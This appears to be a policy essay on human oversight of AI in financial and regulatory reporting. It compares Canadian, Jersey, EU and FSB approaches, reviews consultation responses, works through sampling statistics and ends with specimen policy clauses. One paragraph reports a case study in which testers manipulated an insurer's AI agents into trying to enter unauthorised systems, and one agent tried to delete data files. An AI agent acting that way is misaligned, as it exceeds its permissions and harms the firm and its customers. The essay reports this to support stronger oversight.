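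The extraction tool has a lot of influence because its figures go straight into the published total. The manufacturer could reduce that influence by having employees read the meters at the largest sites. A manager's quick look at the table should not count for much, because of automation bias. The Annex 22 draft has a similar weakness, because it allows less testing of a model if a person uses its output to make the decision. But it also requires records of that person's work, and the person may have to check every output.

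### Should planned checks lower the level?

Canadian departments determine a system's impact level with a questionnaire about the decision, the data and the people affected. The score is a percentage of the maximum, and anything above 50% puts the system in one of the top two levels. A department with strong enough safeguards can deduct 15% of the score. A system that scored 58% would then fall to about 49%, and a person would no longer have to make the final decision.

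Jersey's ladder has the same problem in another form. AI that informs important decisions counts as medium impact if it does not determine the outcome "without meaningful human review". A firm could therefore rely on a review to place a use at the medium level, then apply the lighter checks that level suggests. If the review turned out to be a formality, the use would have been at the wrong level. It is safer to choose the level by asking what would happen if nobody caught an error, and only then decide which safeguards are enough.

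Jersey also describes a case close to the manufacturer's, in which a firm uses generative AI to draft the text of a regulatory report but takes all the figures and facts from approved internal data. Staff verify the draft against that data, and the firm records the reviewer's sign-off. The manufacturer's drafting would fit this example, but its extraction would not, because there the tool produces the figures.

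### Two ways to exclude generative AI

The draft of Annex 22 excludes generative AI from critical uses, which would stop a drug maker from letting a language model decide whether a batch is safe to sell. The European Medicines Agency has been reassessing that exclusion. Certavixx Technologies' *Response to Consultation* describes generative AI and agents as outside the scope of SR 26-2, the 2026 US guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models. Being out of scope doesn't ban banks from using them, but it means banks have to find standards for them elsewhere.

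Certavixx, a technology company, worries that nobody in a bank will then be responsible for the whole system, because separate departments manage the model, the data and the cyber security. It would base the rules on what a system has permission to do. The same model might summarise research, advise an employee on loans or make payments. A rule for "generative AI" would treat all three uses alike, while a rule for "agents" might miss a payment system that its vendor calls a "copilot".

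### The dispute over a minimum

In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, asked for comments on a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The draft offers financial firms a non-binding "menu" of 12 practices, including human oversight, testing and data governance. Large firms with critical uses of AI may need to do more, while small firms or those with low-risk uses can adapt the practices or apply only the relevant ones.

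The Global Financial Markets Association, an umbrella group for three financial trade associations, argues that AI uses differ too much for a single requirement (GFMA, 2026). For an internal productivity tool, automatic alerts and independent tests may work better than a manual review that adds nothing. Firms can also extend their existing risk controls to AI, and a detailed global text could duplicate those controls. It could also add to the confusion for international firms, which already face different rules in different countries.

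The best objection to this is that proportionality tells a firm how much to do above a minimum, but the menu does not set one. In *Response to Consultation*, Shankar S, a governance adviser, points out that a firm could adopt all 12 practices on paper and still be unable to show that they operated when it made a particular decision. Shankar S wants firms to define in advance what evidence would let them defend an important decision to a regulator or customer.

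Even if a regulator can always ask for that evidence, as GFMA could reply, it would need some idea of what is enough. In *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), Skadden expects the practices to influence supervisors even though they are voluntary. Firms could end up with unwritten minimums that vary from one country to the next, which is the outcome GFMA wants to avoid.

Certavixx argues for a written minimum because some failures are so serious that good practice elsewhere can't make up for them. For example, a well-trained board doesn't make it safe to give an agent unrestricted access to customers' money. Its other examples are agents that can use any tool, the lack of a tamper-proof audit trail and an untested emergency stop. If firms think they can choose among the practices, they may assume that strength in one area compensates for such a gap.

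It is hard to decide which uses the minimum should cover. If it covers everything, a firm needs a tamper-proof log even for low-risk tools such as a spell-checker. If it covers only "material" or "high-risk" uses, someone has to define those terms, and firms will have a reason to classify their uses as falling just outside the definition. A firm can also meet a minimum in form only, for example by testing its emergency stop just once.

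Both sides have a commercial interest. GFMA represents firms that would have to pay for extra checks, and some of the companies that asked for more evidence work in AI assurance. One of them, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), took a middle position. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* asks for a written conclusion on each high-risk use, in a format the firm chooses, stating what the firm tested, which risks remain, who approved the use and what changes would reopen the decision. The response also cites AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1.

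A minimum requirement is easiest to justify when it limits what a system can do. Forbidding unrestricted access to customers' money doesn't hinder a spell-checker, because it doesn't need that access. A minimum number of human checks is harder to defend across all uses, because it wastes time where errors are harmless. It therefore makes sense that Canada's directive requires a human to make the final decision only at the upper two levels, although the 15% deduction weakens this requirement.

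The FSB published its final report on 15 October 2026 and kept the practices voluntary. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes one of the report's case studies, in which a life insurer tested AI agents. Testers could manipulate the agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. The FSB did strengthen its advice on agents, and now wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to the Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). It also dropped a suggestion to treat agents as "synthetic employees", because agents do not reason like people. Firms still choose the triggers themselves, without the fixed minimum that some people wanted.

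### Principles, numbers and examples

A principle such as "review must be effective" will still apply when technology changes, but two inspectors may disagree about whether a company has met it. Compliance with a required number of checks is easier to inspect, but the number can be wrong for the case. Checking 60 figures, for example, is enough to test for a 5% error rate but not for 1%. A rule can avoid this problem by specifying the result and the standard of proof. It could require a company to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below a limit the company set in advance.

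Regulators can also publish examples. In *AI in financial services* (2026), the UK's Financial Conduct Authority collects examples of good and poor practice from its supervision and from firms' trials. Examples help most when they explain why a firm set its limits where it did. Certavixx complained that the FSB's draft left out such explanations and contained only success stories, although one case study describes a bank that postponed a trading model after tests showed that it did not consistently beat the old one. GFMA worries that supervisors will treat examples as requirements, so a regulator should state which features of an example matter and which a firm may change.

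### Who decides the level

The company knows most about how it uses AI, but it also saves money by choosing a low risk level. Canada limits this temptation by making government departments complete a standard questionnaire and publish the results, so outsiders can challenge an implausible score. AIUC suggests that a separate department challenge the risk rating of important uses, with an outside assessor if nobody in the firm is independent or expert enough. GFMA thinks the department that uses a low-risk tool could test and monitor it alone. This is reasonable if someone else occasionally checks whether the tool really is low-risk.

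The rule must also state exactly which uses it covers. Under Jersey's guidance, firms should keep a register of AI uses that materially affect their regulated work or customers, but the suggestions in its ladder include recording low-impact uses in the register too. The ladder is not a checklist, so this inconsistency matters little in Jersey. If a binding rule had the same inconsistency, a firm could be penalised for following the wrong passage.

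### Enough reviewers, and a reason to call them

A rule that requires human review can fail if the company sends reviewers more work than they can do. The FSB's draft calls for reviewers to have enough "ability, authority, and incentive to intervene", and suggests investigating those who always approve. Jersey asks for enough people with the right skills. Neither limits the number of cases per reviewer, and a single limit would not suit both invoices and disability files. A rule could instead require the company to set review times by trial, as the benefits office could, and to provide enough staff for the volume it expects or use the tool less if it can't.

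The rule must also state when the tool has to alert a reviewer. The FSB's draft gives the example of a person stepping in when a model reports low confidence. Shankar S objects that a model that is confidently wrong will not alert anyone. The response proposes asking whether the trigger, the reviewer's information and the means of stopping the system are each independent of the system. The manufacturer's random sample of the figures it accepts automatically would be an independent trigger, but a low confidence score would not.

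### Disclosure, protection and penalties

Jersey wants firms to tell customers when they are dealing directly with an AI system. In its draft, the FSB does not expect firms to disclose AI use in all circumstances. Investors would learn very little from a notice in a published report that "AI helped to prepare this statement", because it would be true even if the company had only used AI to correct the spelling. They would learn more from a sentence on how many figures people checked against the invoices and how many errors they found.

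A safe harbour protects a company from some penalties if it has followed defined steps. This gives the company a reason to carry out those steps and keep proof of them, but also a reason to do nothing beyond them. The FSB's draft offers no such protection, since a company that adopts its practices still has to obey local law. A legislator who wanted a safe harbour could limit it to fines. The company would still have to correct the error and compensate anyone it harmed, and it would lose the protection if it had ignored a warning.

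Penalties can also discourage honest reporting. If the manufacturer had to pay a fine for every AI error it reported, employees would report fewer. It is better to penalise missing records, reviews that never took place and errors the company knew about but did not correct. Under voluntary guidance such as Jersey's, penalties can come only from underlying legal duties, like the duty to submit accurate reports.

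### When to test again

Certavixx and AIUC want changes to trigger new tests, because an annual test may come too late or repeat work on a tool that has not changed. AIUC's list of triggers includes a new model version, new instructions or data sources, wider permissions, a different group of customers and a serious incident. The company would repeat only the tests whose results the change could affect. If the manufacturer gives its tool access to email, for example, it would have to test whether the tool can send confidential data to outsiders, but not whether the tool can still read gas bills.

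The company can't respond to a change it doesn't know about. GFMA points out that vendors hold information their customers lack, and that financial firms may have little power to negotiate for it. A rule triggered by changes should therefore also require regular tests on the same set of past cases, such as the manufacturer's monthly run of 100 old invoices.

### Sending individual outputs to a reviewer

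Most of these schemes classify a whole use of AI, but a company can also decide for each output whether a person sees it. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, propose a way to assign responsibility for that decision. They reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found that authors often call for human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule the system. The four layers of their framework cover provenance, the application's logic, human oversight, and governance and redress. They based the framework on a synthesis of the literature, and nobody has yet validated it in practice.

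In a worked example from Chaturvedi and colleagues, a program compares an answer with reference documents and finds that they support three of its four claims. The answer scores 0.75, which is below the organisation's threshold of 0.85, so it goes to a reviewer. Choosing the threshold means deciding how many missed errors to accept in return for fewer false alarms. Chaturvedi and colleagues treat this as a decision someone must answer for, so the organisation records its reasons in the application logic layer. If an answer containing an error scores above the threshold and no reviewer sees it, the person who set the threshold has to explain why, but if a reviewer approved the answer, the reviewer has to explain.

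The threshold can let an unsupported claim avoid review if the paragraph contains enough supported ones. Suppose the manufacturer's paragraph on gas use makes four claims, and only the one about new insulation lacks support. The paragraph scores 0.75 and goes to a reviewer. If the tool instead writes seven claims, six of them supported, the paragraph scores 6 ÷ 7, or 0.857, and the same unsupported claim avoids review. The manufacturer should therefore apply the test to each claim and send every unsupported one to a reviewer.

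### Specimen clauses

The following clauses are illustrations and do not come from any existing law or standard. They assume the manufacturer is writing an internal policy, but a regulator could adapt them.

1. Classification: A use of AI is high-stakes if an uncorrected error could materially mislead investors, affect a person's job, income or legal rights, or commit the company to something it cannot undo. The company must disregard its planned checks when it classifies a use. Someone who is not responsible for the project's budget or deadline must approve the classification.
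2. Review: For each high-stakes use, the company must set a maximum error rate in advance and show with 95% confidence that the output is below it. Reviewers must compare outputs with their sources and look for omissions with a list that the tool did not produce. They must have at least as much time per item as a trial showed they need. A person must decide every case that affects someone's job, income or legal rights.
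3. Reliance: The company may rely on unchecked output only if it has tested the same version of the tool, with the same settings, on similar material. After a change to the model, instructions, data sources or permissions, it must repeat the affected tests before it relies on new output.
4. Records: For each high-stakes output, the company must keep the source, the tool's original output, what the reviewer compared and the reason for any correction, for six years.
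5. Sign-off: The signer must state how many outputs people checked, what they compared them with, and how many errors they found and corrected. The signer must have the power to delay publication.

The energy table is high-stakes because an error could mislead investors. The manager's planned review can't lower the classification. If the manufacturer sets an error limit of 1%, someone has to check 277 randomly chosen figures and find no errors. At five minutes each, that takes 23 hours, or just over three working days. A company that allowed one afternoon would break the second clause even if the table were correct, and an inspector could see this from the schedule. The employee who works from the list of meters should find the second electricity meter.

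Suppose the vendor replaces the model after the tool has read 1,100 of the 2,000 figures. The third clause requires the manufacturer to test the new model on old invoices before relying on the other 900 figures, but the earlier tests still cover the first 1,100. The director can then sign a statement that staff compared 277 randomly chosen figures with their invoices, found no errors, and added one meter that was missing from the table. The records can confirm or disprove each part of that statement.

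Some words still need judgement. The manufacturer has to decide whether a scanned German gas bill is "similar material" to a clean English one, and two careful people might disagree. Measuring accuracy separately for each type of invoice would settle many of these cases, but not those involving a format the company has never seen.

The clauses work badly for the chatbot that answers investors. It gives about 3,000 answers in a working week, and the manufacturer might again set a limit of 1%. Employees would read a random sample of 284 answers, and the chatbot would pass if they found no errors. Suppose, though, that one of the 3,000 answers promised a large shareholder that there would be no further restatements. The sample would have only about a 9% chance of including it. To have a 95% chance of finding it, employees would need to read 2,850 answers, and by then the shareholder might already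 have acted on the promise.

The second clause treats every error alike, which is reasonable for 2,000 energy figures if the largest ones get a separate check. In a chatbot conversation, nobody knows in advance which answer will matter most, so the manufacturer would need a separate clause. That clause could, for example, send every question about the future to an employee, but more investors would then have to wait for a reply.
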